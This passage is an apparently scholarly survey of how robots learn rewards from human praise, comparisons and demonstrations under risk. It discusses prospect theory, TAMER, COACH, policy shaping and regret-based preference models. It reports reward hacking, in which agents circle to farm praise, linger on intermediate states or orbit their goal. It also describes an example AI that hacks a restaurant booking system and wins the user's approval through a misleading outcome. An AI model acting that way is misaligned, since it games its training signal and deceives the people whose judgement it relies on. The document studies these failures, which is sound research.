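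The weight of 0.081 is almost exactly the pessimist's 8%. Someone who knows that the chance is 3% but gives it the weight of 8% will make many of the same choices as someone who believes it is 8%. Test trips can correct the second person's belief, but the first person would learn nothing new from them. A learning program that allows for neither possibility can misjudge what the teacher values. Using simulated teachers, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that a program that assumed expected utility did worse at recovering the reward, apparently because it treated the weighting of risks as part of what the teacher valued.

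Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that prospect theory is a flawed guide to good choice, because its answer depends on how someone describes the options. Suppose the chance of a fall is 2%. A teacher who measures gains and losses from zero values the short route at 1.9 and the long route at 7.6, and so picks the long one. Another teacher, who is used to quick trips, measures from 16. The long route is then a certain loss of 6, with a value of −10.9, and the short route is a 2% chance of losing 116, with a value of −9.2, so this teacher picks the short one. Both teachers face the same routes, returns and chances, and neither is mistaken about them. Tversky and Kahneman call theirs "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", and a robot that copied it would be cautious, but its choices would also depend on how the options were worded.

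### How people choose

People are often cautious when money is at stake. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions, and 6% to 15% sought risk. Far fewer studies have looked at people teaching an agent.

In the 2016 paper *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students to praise or criticise an agent on two grids. One was the grid with pits along one of its two routes, which the researchers also used with their simulated teachers. The other had two routes that mirrored each other. The researchers then asked the students which path, if any, they had favoured.

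On the grid with pits, six people said they preferred the safer path, mostly because it was "less dangerous" or gave the agent less chance of falling in. The other four had no preference. One of them wanted the agent to learn more than one path, and another wanted it to reach the goal as fast as possible. On the grid without pits, nobody had a preference.

With ten people, the result is compatible with anything from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths of all such teachers preferring the safer path. It is a little more telling that nobody preferred the path along the pits. If the six had been equally likely to favour either path, there would have been only a 1 in 64 chance of them all choosing the safe one. But they stated these preferences in an interview, and the abstract gives no count of how many followed the same pattern in their praise and criticism.

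Their reasons don't show which of the four teachers they resemble, either. "Less chance of falling" could reflect a belief that the learner still makes random moves, a dislike of falls or an aversion to risk. A trained agent lost nothing by taking the safer path, so the study doesn't show whether any of the six would have given up 2.52 a trip for it.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, did attach a monetary cost to the safer choice, although their participants were choosing for themselves, not teaching. They told 30 people online to imagine returning a hired car and coming to a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for bringing the car back late. Most people stopped when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which was the better choice on average. Most also stopped when the chance was 5%, even though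 accelerating was then better on average. But they did generally take averages into account, choosing the better option 93% of the time when the averages were far apart.

Kwon and colleagues then fitted two models to the answers. One assumed that people usually pick the option with the best average but sometimes make mistakes, and the other was prospect theory. The models did equally well when the chance of a red light was 95%, but when it was 5%, only prospect theory predicted that people would stop. The researchers conclude that drivers overestimated the chance of a red light, but in one version of the question they had told participants that it was 5%. The fitted curve shows how heavily people weighted the chance, not what they believed it to be.

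In another task, people and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of 50 people asked online chose the stable tower. Ten people in the laboratory chose it on 75% of trials, even after ten practice rounds and being encouraged to score as many points as they could. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup its partner would reach for, the pair finished sooner. The robot no longer predicted that its partner would gamble, but it was not being cautious itself.

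People who chose the sure 20 points gave up only one point on average, so their choice is weak evidence of how much they would give up for safety. It also shows that values fitted in one setting carry over poorly to another. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students, prospect theory makes the unstable tower equivalent to a sure 22.8 points and so predicts that people would choose the tower. Kwon and colleagues got their good predictions by fitting the model separately to each task.

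Their last experiment, a maze game with 17 players, most closely resembles the choice between the two routes. Fifteen players chose a path that guaranteed 0.9 points, with a small chance of slightly more, over one that gave 1.6 points but had a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier path was better on average. Yet in the same maze, twelve of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Tversky and Kahneman likewise found almost no correlation between students' caution about likely gains and their caution about unlikely losses, and concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. So a teacher who keeps the robot away from the drop may still be happy for it to gamble on the lift.

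## Whether feedback is a reward or an instruction

A teacher who wants the robot to keep away from the drop walks beside it along the long route and says "good" after each of the ten steps. The robot receives only the praise, not the teacher's reason for preferring that route, and its program has to turn each "good" into some change in behaviour. It can do that in at least three ways, which can send the robot to different places.

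### Three readings of praise

A program can treat praise as a reward to accumulate. It gives each "good" a number, adds that number to the rewards the robot already gets, and looks for the policy with the highest total. If a "good" is worth 1, the long route's return rises from 10 to 20. The short route's return stays at 12.52, so the robot takes the long route, as the teacher wanted.

A program can also treat praise as a judgement relative to the robot's current behaviour. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would normally do in that state:

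A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

The teacher who counts a fall as −300 values the short route at 6.52. If the robot takes the short route nine times in ten, this teacher expects an average of 6.87 at the fork, and turning onto the long route is 3.13 better than that average. If the robot takes the long route nine times in ten, the same turn is only 0.35 better than average, and if it always takes the long route, the advantage is zero. A teacher who bases feedback on this advantage praises the robot less as it improves, so silence does not mean disapproval.

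The program can instead take "good" as an instruction, a label that marks the step as the right one on that tile. The labels are then evidence about a policy the teacher has in mind. The robot tries to infer and follow that policy, and has no reason to collect labels for their own sake.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) defines each reading exactly. The feedback for a step equals the step's reward, its advantage, or a score of 1 if the step matches the teacher's intended policy and 0 if it doesn't.

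What a robot does after its teacher leaves depends on whether it treated praise as a reward or an instruction. Without the praise, the long route is worth 10 again, so a robot that was accumulating praise switches to the short one, while a robot that took the praise as an instruction keeps taking the long route. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people expect each other to keep going in this way. Their example is a toddler whose mother encourages her to keep trying to open a box and then leaves the room. The child keeps trying, although a learner that only wanted encouragement would have stopped.

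### When circling pays better than arriving

Suppose the program treats each "good" as a reward of 3. A step forward along the long route then earns 3 − 1 = 2, and a step back, which the teacher says nothing about, loses 1. Going back one tile and forward again therefore adds 1 to the return. A direct trip returns 20 − 10 + 30 = 40. If its battery lasts 100 steps, the robot can raise its return to 85 by going back and forth 45 times before docking. With no limit on its steps, it never has a reason to dock.

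Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a series of moves that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain. One exists here if a "good" is worth more than 2, because the agent then gains by shuttling back and forth. If the teacher says "good" to every step on the long route, including steps in the wrong direction, that limit drops to 1. A "good" must also be worth more than 0.252, or ten of them won't make up the short route's lead of 2.52. A person who says "good" isn't choosing a number, so somebody else has to find one in this range.

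A teacher could remove the cycle by scolding each backward step as strongly as they praise each forward one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general version of this in 1999. Extra reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if the amount for each step is the change in some fixed score for progress, adjusted for discounting, because the agent then loses by going back whatever it gained by going forward.

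Feedback that tracks the advantage doesn't reward circling either. The advantages of the actions a policy takes average to zero in every state, so an agent gains nothing on average by making the trip longer.

### The dog and the garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give feedback that a reward-accumulating learner could exploit. They used a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden. The teacher has to get the dog into the house by the path, which takes four moves. After each move, the teacher sets a slider anywhere between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

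A teacher who rewards every correct move and punishes every wrong one may create a loop. The dog can walk up the path and along the top, cut back through the garden to the start, and repeat. If the rewards on the path outweigh the punishment in the garden, going round again brings more reward than entering the house. A learner that reads the feedback as instructions has no reason to repeat the loop.

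*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported those first experiments again and added several more, with 737 people in all.

| What people taught | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 different dogs, each making a single move | 39 | 36 created an exploitable loop |
| The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 80 | 71 created one |
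| One dog that improved over eight days | 37 | On the last day, the loop through the garden still earned 0.67 on average |
| One dog that improved, with seven perfect days in a row | 41 | The loop earned 0.19, too little to distinguish from zero |
| Dogs or a child that learned from the feedback | 540 | People could teach the whole task only to learners that read feedback as instructions |

In the first experiment, the loop through the garden earned the dog 1.20 on average, more than the largest treat. People seemed to know that the dog gained from this. When asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four words of praise than nothing at all.

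Most of the 39 people taught in one of two styles. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even one away from the house, so their dogs could have earned treats by pacing back and forth. In the 2015 analysis, only one person's feedback would have suited a learner that accumulates reward.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence because the learners in it could respond. It covers three experiments with 180 people each. In each experiment, four of the six programs accumulated reward, and two treated the feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path. The reward-accumulating programs then tended to stay there, collecting praise, while the other two went into the house. A simulated teacher who rewarded only entering the house, and punished stepping into the garden or walking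 backwards, could train all six, so the task was not impossible for the reward-accumulating programs.

People could see the dogs circling but didn't praise them less. In two of the experiments, they gave slightly more praise to some of the learners that were exploiting them. The better a program was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to train. Results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet.

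These results are strong evidence against the idea that people give praise as a reward for the learner to maximise. They are weaker evidence that people mean it as an instruction, since the experiments compared only two kinds of learner on one small grid. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a different ranking of learners. In that study, 305 people taught simulated dogs to head for a door at one end of a row of four tiles, starting from any tile. Some dogs used Q-learning with various discount factors, and others treated feedback as a signal about the right action. The researchers proved that a perfect teacher would take the same time with every dog, about 11 steps on average. But people did best with the Q-learning dogs that gave the least weight to future rewards, better even than with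 the dogs that treated feedback as a signal.

A dog that ignores the future treats each treat as a mark for the move it has just made, and no loop can tempt it. So the two sets of experiments agree about the robot's case. People expect a learner to apply "good" to the step they are commenting on, and they don't expect it to plan its day around hearing the word again. (The tasks also differed in a way that may matter. Chuang and colleagues showed people each dog's current preferences on a "brain scanner", while the teachers in the garden had to infer them from its moves.)

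Punishment may work much the same way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one.

### The same step, praised and then scolded

A fixed label for each step doesn't fit people's feedback perfectly either. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a dog that started out "bad", "alright" or "good" at its task. In the first two rounds, bad dogs walked straight through the forbidden tiles, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

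The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third round, which was the same in all three groups. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave it an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The advantage reading correctly predicts praise for the bad dog, because the detour was an improvement on its past behavior, and scolding for the good dog, because it had done better before. The alright dog was only doing what it had always done, so its advantage was about zero, but people scolded it the most.

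This means the teacher may praise the robot's route without approving of it. Suppose the robot used to run along the edge and now keeps one tile away. The teacher says "good", meaning that this is better than before. A robot that takes the word as an instruction will conclude that one tile is the right distance, and will mistake the teacher's later criticism for a change of mind.

### TAMER, COACH and policy shaping

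Three well-known algorithms each build in one of these assumptions about feedback.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), by Knox and Stone, learns to predict how much praise or criticism each action would get in each state, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It treats feedback as a number attached to a step, as the reward reading does, but never adds up praise over future steps, so it gains nothing by walking in circles to collect more praise.

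TAMER's weakness is that the teacher has to keep the size of the rewards consistent. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for doing so, and it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the total it had learned to expect for staying, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for moving. Similarly, if a teacher first praises a TAMER robot repeatedly for taking the long route and later only nods, the nod could make the robot leave that route.

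COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, and it treats feedback as the advantage. After each step, it adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the chance that the policy picks action a in state s, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the adjustment. ∇ marks the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Any praise, however faint, therefore makes the action more likely, and any criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the robot trying some actions more often than others. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these adjustments raise the policy's value until no small change would improve it further.

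Value here means the value the teacher uses to judge each step. If the teacher counts a fall as −300, COACH moves the robot towards the long route, regardless of the penalty the designer set. The algorithm doesn't need a reward from the designer.

On the wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies COACH could use.

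Shah and colleagues showed that COACH can settle on a worse policy than it should under all three kinds of feedback, partly because it ignores the discount factor. They proved that a variant, E-COACH, converges under all of them. How the feedback is interpreted still matters, because E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of whatever feedback it gets. For labels, the proof assumes that an agent doing the right thing receives a 1 at every step for ever. A trip that ends at the dock breaks this assumption because the labels stop. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot on the last tile would get 1 for docking at once, but 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for stepping back, stepping forward and then docking, so the detour scores higher even though every label is correct.

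Policy shaping avoids this by treating feedback purely as evidence of which action is right. In the version that Sahni and colleagues used, the agent assumes that a right action is praised with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so one "good" multiplies the odds that the action was right by 3.5. It assumes that a right action is criticized with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, so one criticism halves those odds. The agent combines this evidence with what it learns from the environment by Q-learning.

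Suppose the agent combines its own estimates with the feedback by multiplying the two sets of odds, and its estimates favour the short route by 9 to 1. If each "good" for turning onto the long route multiplies the odds for that route by 3.5, two are enough to make the agent favour it, since 3.5 × 3.5 is 12.25. If its estimates favoured the short route by 99 to 1, it would take four. Feedback on an action counts only for the state in which the agent took it, so only one of the ten "goods" from a single trip affects the choice at the fork.

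Any of the four teachers in the last section could give an instruction, even the one with a strict rule, who has no number for how bad the short route is. But an instruction doesn't include the reason for it, so the robot would keep following it after the owner put up the railing.

The agents on the grid with pits also learned by policy shaping. Even a teacher who steered the agent along the pits trained it faster than the teacher who approved of both routes did.

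The ranking depended on the agent always starting from the same tile. On a larger grid, where each attempt began on a random tile, the agent whose teacher approved of every good route did best in the long run. The risk-loving teacher's agent did worse than the cautious teacher's at first but overtook it after about 15 attempts, because it had learned how to walk near the pits and now sometimes started near them. A teacher who praises only the long route may therefore leave the agent badly prepared to start near a pit.

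### Mistaking a means for an end

Developers often let the agent maximise the output of a reward model instead of using praise directly, which again treats feedback as a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can lead to very bad results even when the learned reward is only slightly wrong.

The mistake they study is confusing reward with value. A doorway halfway along the long route has a high value because it leads to the dock, but there is no reward for being in the doorway itself. People who compare clips of the robot will tend to prefer one that ends in the doorway, and the reward model may then learn to reward standing in doorways.

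Their example has three states, which amount to a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. With specific numbers, it works like this:

- Waiting earns 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds only one time in 50.
- The stepping stone costs 1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal earns 20 and then sends the agent back to waiting.

The best policy is to keep moving. A full round takes 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step.

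Suppose the learned reward is right about waiting and about the goal but gives the stepping stone +1 because it leads somewhere good. A full round then earns 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore go to the stepping stone and stay there, even though no policy earns less under the true reward.

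The theorem concerns a learned reward that blends the true reward with the value. However small the share of value, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to. With the numbers above, a share of about 7% is enough. For a goal worth 200 that the agent can very rarely reach, about 0.5% is enough.

Ordinary training methods could produce far more confusion than that. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points out that a person who judged clips this way would not care whether a robot was walking towards a treasure or away from it, as long as the clip ended before it arrived. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count the value of the state where the clip ends. They prove that if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state,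 and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to an additive constant. In the three-state example, the agent then stays on the stepping stone whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.02.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact blends of this kind. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily linger in promising ones. Something like this has already happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder that the player has to use on the way to a key, and stayed there. In older cases with hand-written rewards, a simulated boat circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing its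 race, and a simulated bicycle rode around its destination because it earned reward for getting closer.

A cautious teacher has many steps to praise that are only means to an end. Suppose the robot has to pass the drop on an errand, and the teacher, relieved, says "good" when it reaches the tile beyond. Reaching the tile is valuable because the robot is then out of danger. If the reward model treats reaching it as an end in itself, the robot can earn the praise again by going back and passing the drop a second time.

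Marklund and colleagues contrast this with a reward model that learns the advantage under the best policy. Every right step then scores zero and every wrong step scores less, so the agent cannot collect positive reward on any tile, and the best policy stays the same. They also caution that agents did poorly in work by Knox and colleagues when the learned advantages were only approximate. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed another remedy: learning the reward and the value as two separate functions from the same comparisons. The agent could then tell that the teacher likes the doorway because it leads to the dock. But separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in the three-state example even a little value left in the reward keeps the agent on the stepping stone.

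## Why comparing outcomes can hide a teacher's caution

The teacher now watches recordings of the robot's trips in pairs and picks the better trip from each pair. Reward models are usually trained on choices like these. A teacher who dreads a fall can compare any number of pairs without the robot learning which route to take.

### From choices to rewards

A program that learns from choices needs a rule that connects them to rewards. Most programs use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that the teacher prefers clip A to clip B:

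P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards in clip A. A teacher who follows the formula is equally likely to pick either of two clips with equal sums, but picks the clip with the higher sum 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point and 95% of the time when it is 3 points. The program isn't given the rewards, so it starts with a guess, calculates how probable that guess makes the teacher's actual choices, and adjusts the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible.

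Many sets of rewards may fit the same choices, but this often doesn't matter. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call such ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended application. The robot's application is finding the best policy.

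*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines identifiability roughly as follows. Suppose the teacher compares every possible pair of clips of a given length, infinitely often. The teacher's reward is identifiable if every reward that best fits those comparisons has the same best policies as the true reward. If it is not identifiable, more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

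### A win of 11 or a win of 9

The counterexample has one decision, between a safe action that always gives 0 and a risky action that gives either a win or −10 with equal probability. The learner doesn't know how much the teacher values the win.

| | Win is worth 11 | Win is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |
| Teacher's ranking of the three clips | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |

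A teacher who always picks the better outcome gives the same three answers in both columns, however many times the questions are repeated. The answers would also be the same if the win were worth a hundredth of a point or a million points.

The robot's two routes have the same structure, with the quick trip as the win, the slow trip as the safe result and the fall as the loss. A teacher who counts a fall as −100 and one who counts it as −300 both rank the three outcomes in that order. So do the pessimist and the risk-averse teacher, since both agree that a quick arrival is better than a slow one once it has happened. Of the four cautious teachers, only the one with a rule against going near the drop would pick the slow trip over the quick one.

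Rankings of sure outcomes give only their order. A choice under risk also depends on how much worse the slow trip is than the quick one, compared with how much worse the fall is than either trip.

Comparing outcomes can also hide a teacher's boldness. Knox and colleagues built small simulated grids with a safe exit worth 50 and risky exits that gave one of two rewards with equal chances. A simulated teacher compared 3,000 pairs of clips per grid by their outcomes, without error. When the risky exits gave 100 or −1,000, the learner failed to find a near-optimal policy in any of ten grids. It also failed in all ten when they gave 1,000 or −50, even though the risky exits were then worth far more on average than the safe one.

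### What mistakes and gambles reveal

A teacher who sometimes picks the worse clip can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes are more common when two clips are close in value, so the rate of mistakes indicates how much their values differ.

Suppose this teacher's choices are noisy, so that it picks the safe result over the loss, which is 10 points worse, only 73.1% of the time. It would then pick the win over the safe result 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 11 points more than the safe result, and 71.1% of the time if it is worth 9 more. The learner just has to find out which of the two comparisons the teacher gets right more often, but it takes about 4,000 answers to each question for the difference between the two rates to exceed two standard errors.

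Noisy answers let the learner find a near-optimal policy in all ten simulated grids where the risky exits gave rewards of 100 or −1,000, but they didn't help in any of the ten where the rewards were 1,000 or −50.

Noise in a teacher's answers is almost useless for measuring how bad a rare disaster is. A teacher might pick the quick trip over the slow one, a gap of 6 points, 75% of the time. If a fall counts as −100, the formula implies that this teacher will mistakenly prefer a fall to the slow trip about once in 560 million comparisons. If a fall counts as −300, the mistake is even rarer, and nobody will ever collect enough answers to tell the two values apart. The method also relies on mistakes following the formula. A teacher who errs through inattention may do so equally often on every pair, and those errors contain no information about how far apart the outcomes are in value.

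Asking about gambles is much quicker. The program can ask the teacher to choose between a certain slow trip and a gamble with a 97% chance of a quick trip and a 3% chance of a fall. One answer distinguishes the teacher who counts a fall as −100 from the one who counts it as −300, provided both believe the 3% figure and judge gambles by their average value. The program can then vary the chance of a fall, halving the remaining range with each question, and find the teacher's break-even point to within one percentage point after seven answers. Knox and colleagues note that Skalse and colleagues also used comparisons between distributions of trips when they studied what this kind of feedback can identify.

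### The price of a step

Comparing sums of reward has another weakness, which noise does not fix. Suppose every clip lasts three steps, and the learner's reward for each step is half a point too high. Every clip's sum then rises by 1.5, so the differences between clips stay the same and the formula predicts the same choices.

Whole trips differ in length, though, so an extra half point per step adds 5 to the ten-step route and only 2 to a successful trip on the four-step route. With a penalty of 1 point per step, the short route leads by 12.52 to 10. With a penalty of half a point, the long route leads by 15 to about 14.5. Both penalties fit the comparisons equally well, so the robot's apparent caution or boldness could just reflect how the program happened to choose between them. A learner that ended up with a positive reward per step could keep adding to its total by never docking.

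Knox and colleagues suggest including clips in which the trip ends early and setting the reward after the end to zero. This gives the reward scale a fixed reference point, but it adds an assumption that the teacher never stated.

### Judging the decision

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, whatever the outcome. They measure this by regret, which is the value that each action gives up compared with the best one available:

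regret(clip) = sum over its steps of [v\*(s) − q\*(s, a)]

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

The asterisks mean the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. An action's regret is the negative of its advantage under the best policy, so a clip containing only best actions has zero regret.

For a teacher who counts a fall as −300, taking the short route has a regret of 10 − 6.52 = 3.48, even on a trip that ends well. This teacher picks the slow trip over a quick, lucky one about 97% of the time, and the robot can learn this preference from ordinary clips. In the counterexample, a teacher prefers the safe clip to both risky ones if the win is worth 9 to them, but prefers both risky clips to the safe one if it is worth 11.

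The paper proves that a reward is always identifiable from such answers, with or without noise. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for clips made up entirely of best actions. With unlimited comparisons, the learner finds out which clips the teacher ranks highest, and together these clips contain every best action in every state. Any reward that reproduces the ranking must have the same clips at the top, so it has the same best policies.

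The theorem requires judgments that few people seem likely to make. A teacher who counts a fall as −100 and judges only decisions has to regard the short route as correct even when the robot falls, and will prefer a clip of the fall to a clip of a slow, safe arrival about 93% of the time. Knox and colleagues say only that they suspect people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do.

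The teacher also has to recognise a good decision, and may struggle to do so when the task is unfamiliar or partly hidden from them. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks into the bookings and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Asking this user to judge the decision would change nothing unless the user could see how the system got the table.

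### The delivery grid

To find out how people compare clips, Knox and colleagues showed them a delivery van moving on a grid of 100 tiles. People first learned what each event was worth and practised driving the van. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins added a small amount, and roadblocks subtracted a small amount. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

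Regret predicted the answers better than sums of reward did. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for sums and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret formula typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the sum formula and 50% for a coin toss. Both formulas still leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

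The difference was larger when the researchers trained agents on the answers. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible policy, the agent that assumed regret scored 0.999 with the first 1,437 answers, and the one that assumed sums scored −12.7. The cause was the problem with the per-step penalty, which arose because none of these clips ended early. After the researchers added clips that did, both methods learned near-optimal driving from the full set of answers, and the regret method did so more often from small samples. But when they tested the learned rewards on a hundred other grids, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods.

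The van always moved as intended, so the experiment involved no luck. Without luck, the regret of a clip depends only on the rewards in it and on the values of the states where it starts and ends. The results are good evidence that people care about the state a clip leaves the van in, such as heading for a sheep. They don't show that people would criticise a shortcut that happened to turn out well.

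### Asking a different question

If people can judge either way, a designer could ask for the judgement the program needs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this on the delivery task with three groups of nine people. One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a control group said which path they preferred. Asking about outcomes caused a small but significant shift towards judging by sums of reward. Asking about decisions made no significant difference, perhaps because people already leaned that way.

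A further experiment is more relevant to the drop because it involved luck. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so entering one was a good gamble far from the goal and a bad one close to it. With ten people per group, asking about decision-making again produced no significant shift. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did move people towards judging decisions, although the researchers had designed that question to get people to judge where the van ended up.

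Training had a stronger effect. People who learned to calculate regret used it to compare clips in the same task but not in a new one, and the researchers suspect that the calculation had tired them out. The researchers also suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions, because winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision.

A program that mistakenly treats answers about decisions as answers about outcomes may still behave well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that such a program learns the advantage of each action and treats it as a reward. If it learns the advantages exactly, its behavior still reflects the teacher's caution about the drop. Because learned advantages are usually only approximate, they recommend simply taking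 the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Their analysis may help explain why the standard method works as often as it does, even though the method's assumption fits people poorly.

### When the attitude to risk is unknown

The theorem about regret assumes that the teacher weighs outcomes by their true chances, but the pessimist overestimates the chance of a fall at 8% and sees a regret of 3.28 in taking the short route. A learner that is sure the chance is 3% can explain that regret only by changing the reward. It will conclude that a fall counts as about −293 and mistake the pessimist for the teacher who counts a fall as −300.

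Tung and colleagues studied a similar confusion with teachers who weight risks as prospect theory describes. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The robot had seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and they ran each one 50 times in each scene to get a spread of results. They scored every result on five features: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress, smoothness and collisions.

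The simulated teachers compared actions by the whole spread of possible results, so every question was a choice between gambles. One teacher averaged utilities, another used the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman had fitted to their students, and a third used more extreme values. All three had the same underlying reward. Two programs then learned from the answers. One assumed that the teacher averaged utilities, while the other estimated the reward and the teacher's attitude to risk together.

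Each program did best with the kind of teacher it assumed. With the averaging teacher, the more flexible program needed more data because it had extra numbers to estimate. With the two risk-sensitive teachers, the flexible program's choices improved steadily as the answers accumulated, while those of the program that assumed averaging stayed further from what the teacher would have chosen. Tung and colleagues inferred from these choices that the program that assumed averaging had distorted the reward. They did not report comparing the learned rewards with the true ones, and no people took part in the study.

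The teacher who squares the chance of avoiding a fall, as in Buchak's theory, accepts the short route when the chance of a fall is below about 2.6%. A learner that assumes the teacher averages outcomes can match that threshold by counting a fall as −213, although the teacher counts it as −100. The learner will then choose correctly between the two routes whatever the chance of a fall. But if the robot is certain to fall unless it takes a 170-step detour with a return of −150, the learner will choose the detour even though the teacher would prefer the fall.

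### Cautious drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what a person does, usually on the assumption that the person is trying to get the best average result. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extending earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues. In their model, a person may judge an action by the average of its worst results, such as the worst tenth, or by another of a family of measures that range from the ordinary average to the single worst case.

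In a test of the method, ten people in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Some kept well back and others took chances. From about a minute of driving per person, the method could imitate styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted what people did better than a model based on averages, especially when a collision was possible.

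Caution of this kind is hard to tell from pessimism because, by a theorem behind the method, every measure in the family is equivalent to taking an ordinary average under the worst of some set of probabilities. For example, a cautious teacher might judge the short route by the worst 37.5% of its trips. Falls make up 3 of those 37.5 percentage points, or 8%, so this teacher values the route at 6.72, exactly as the pessimist does. The two teachers value the lift differently. Half of its trips are slow, so the worst 37.5% are all slow, and the cautious teacher values it at 4. The pessimist, who has no doubts about the lift, values it at 10.

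Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that one model covers both a dislike of risk and uncertainty about the chances. People seem to dislike not knowing the chances. Offered $10 for drawing a red ball, most prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mix, and they still prefer it when black is the winning colour. The reason for a driver's caution hardly matters if a robot only has to imitate or predict the driver, but it matters a great deal if the robot has watched a thousand safe trips and has to judge whether its teacher would now change their mind.

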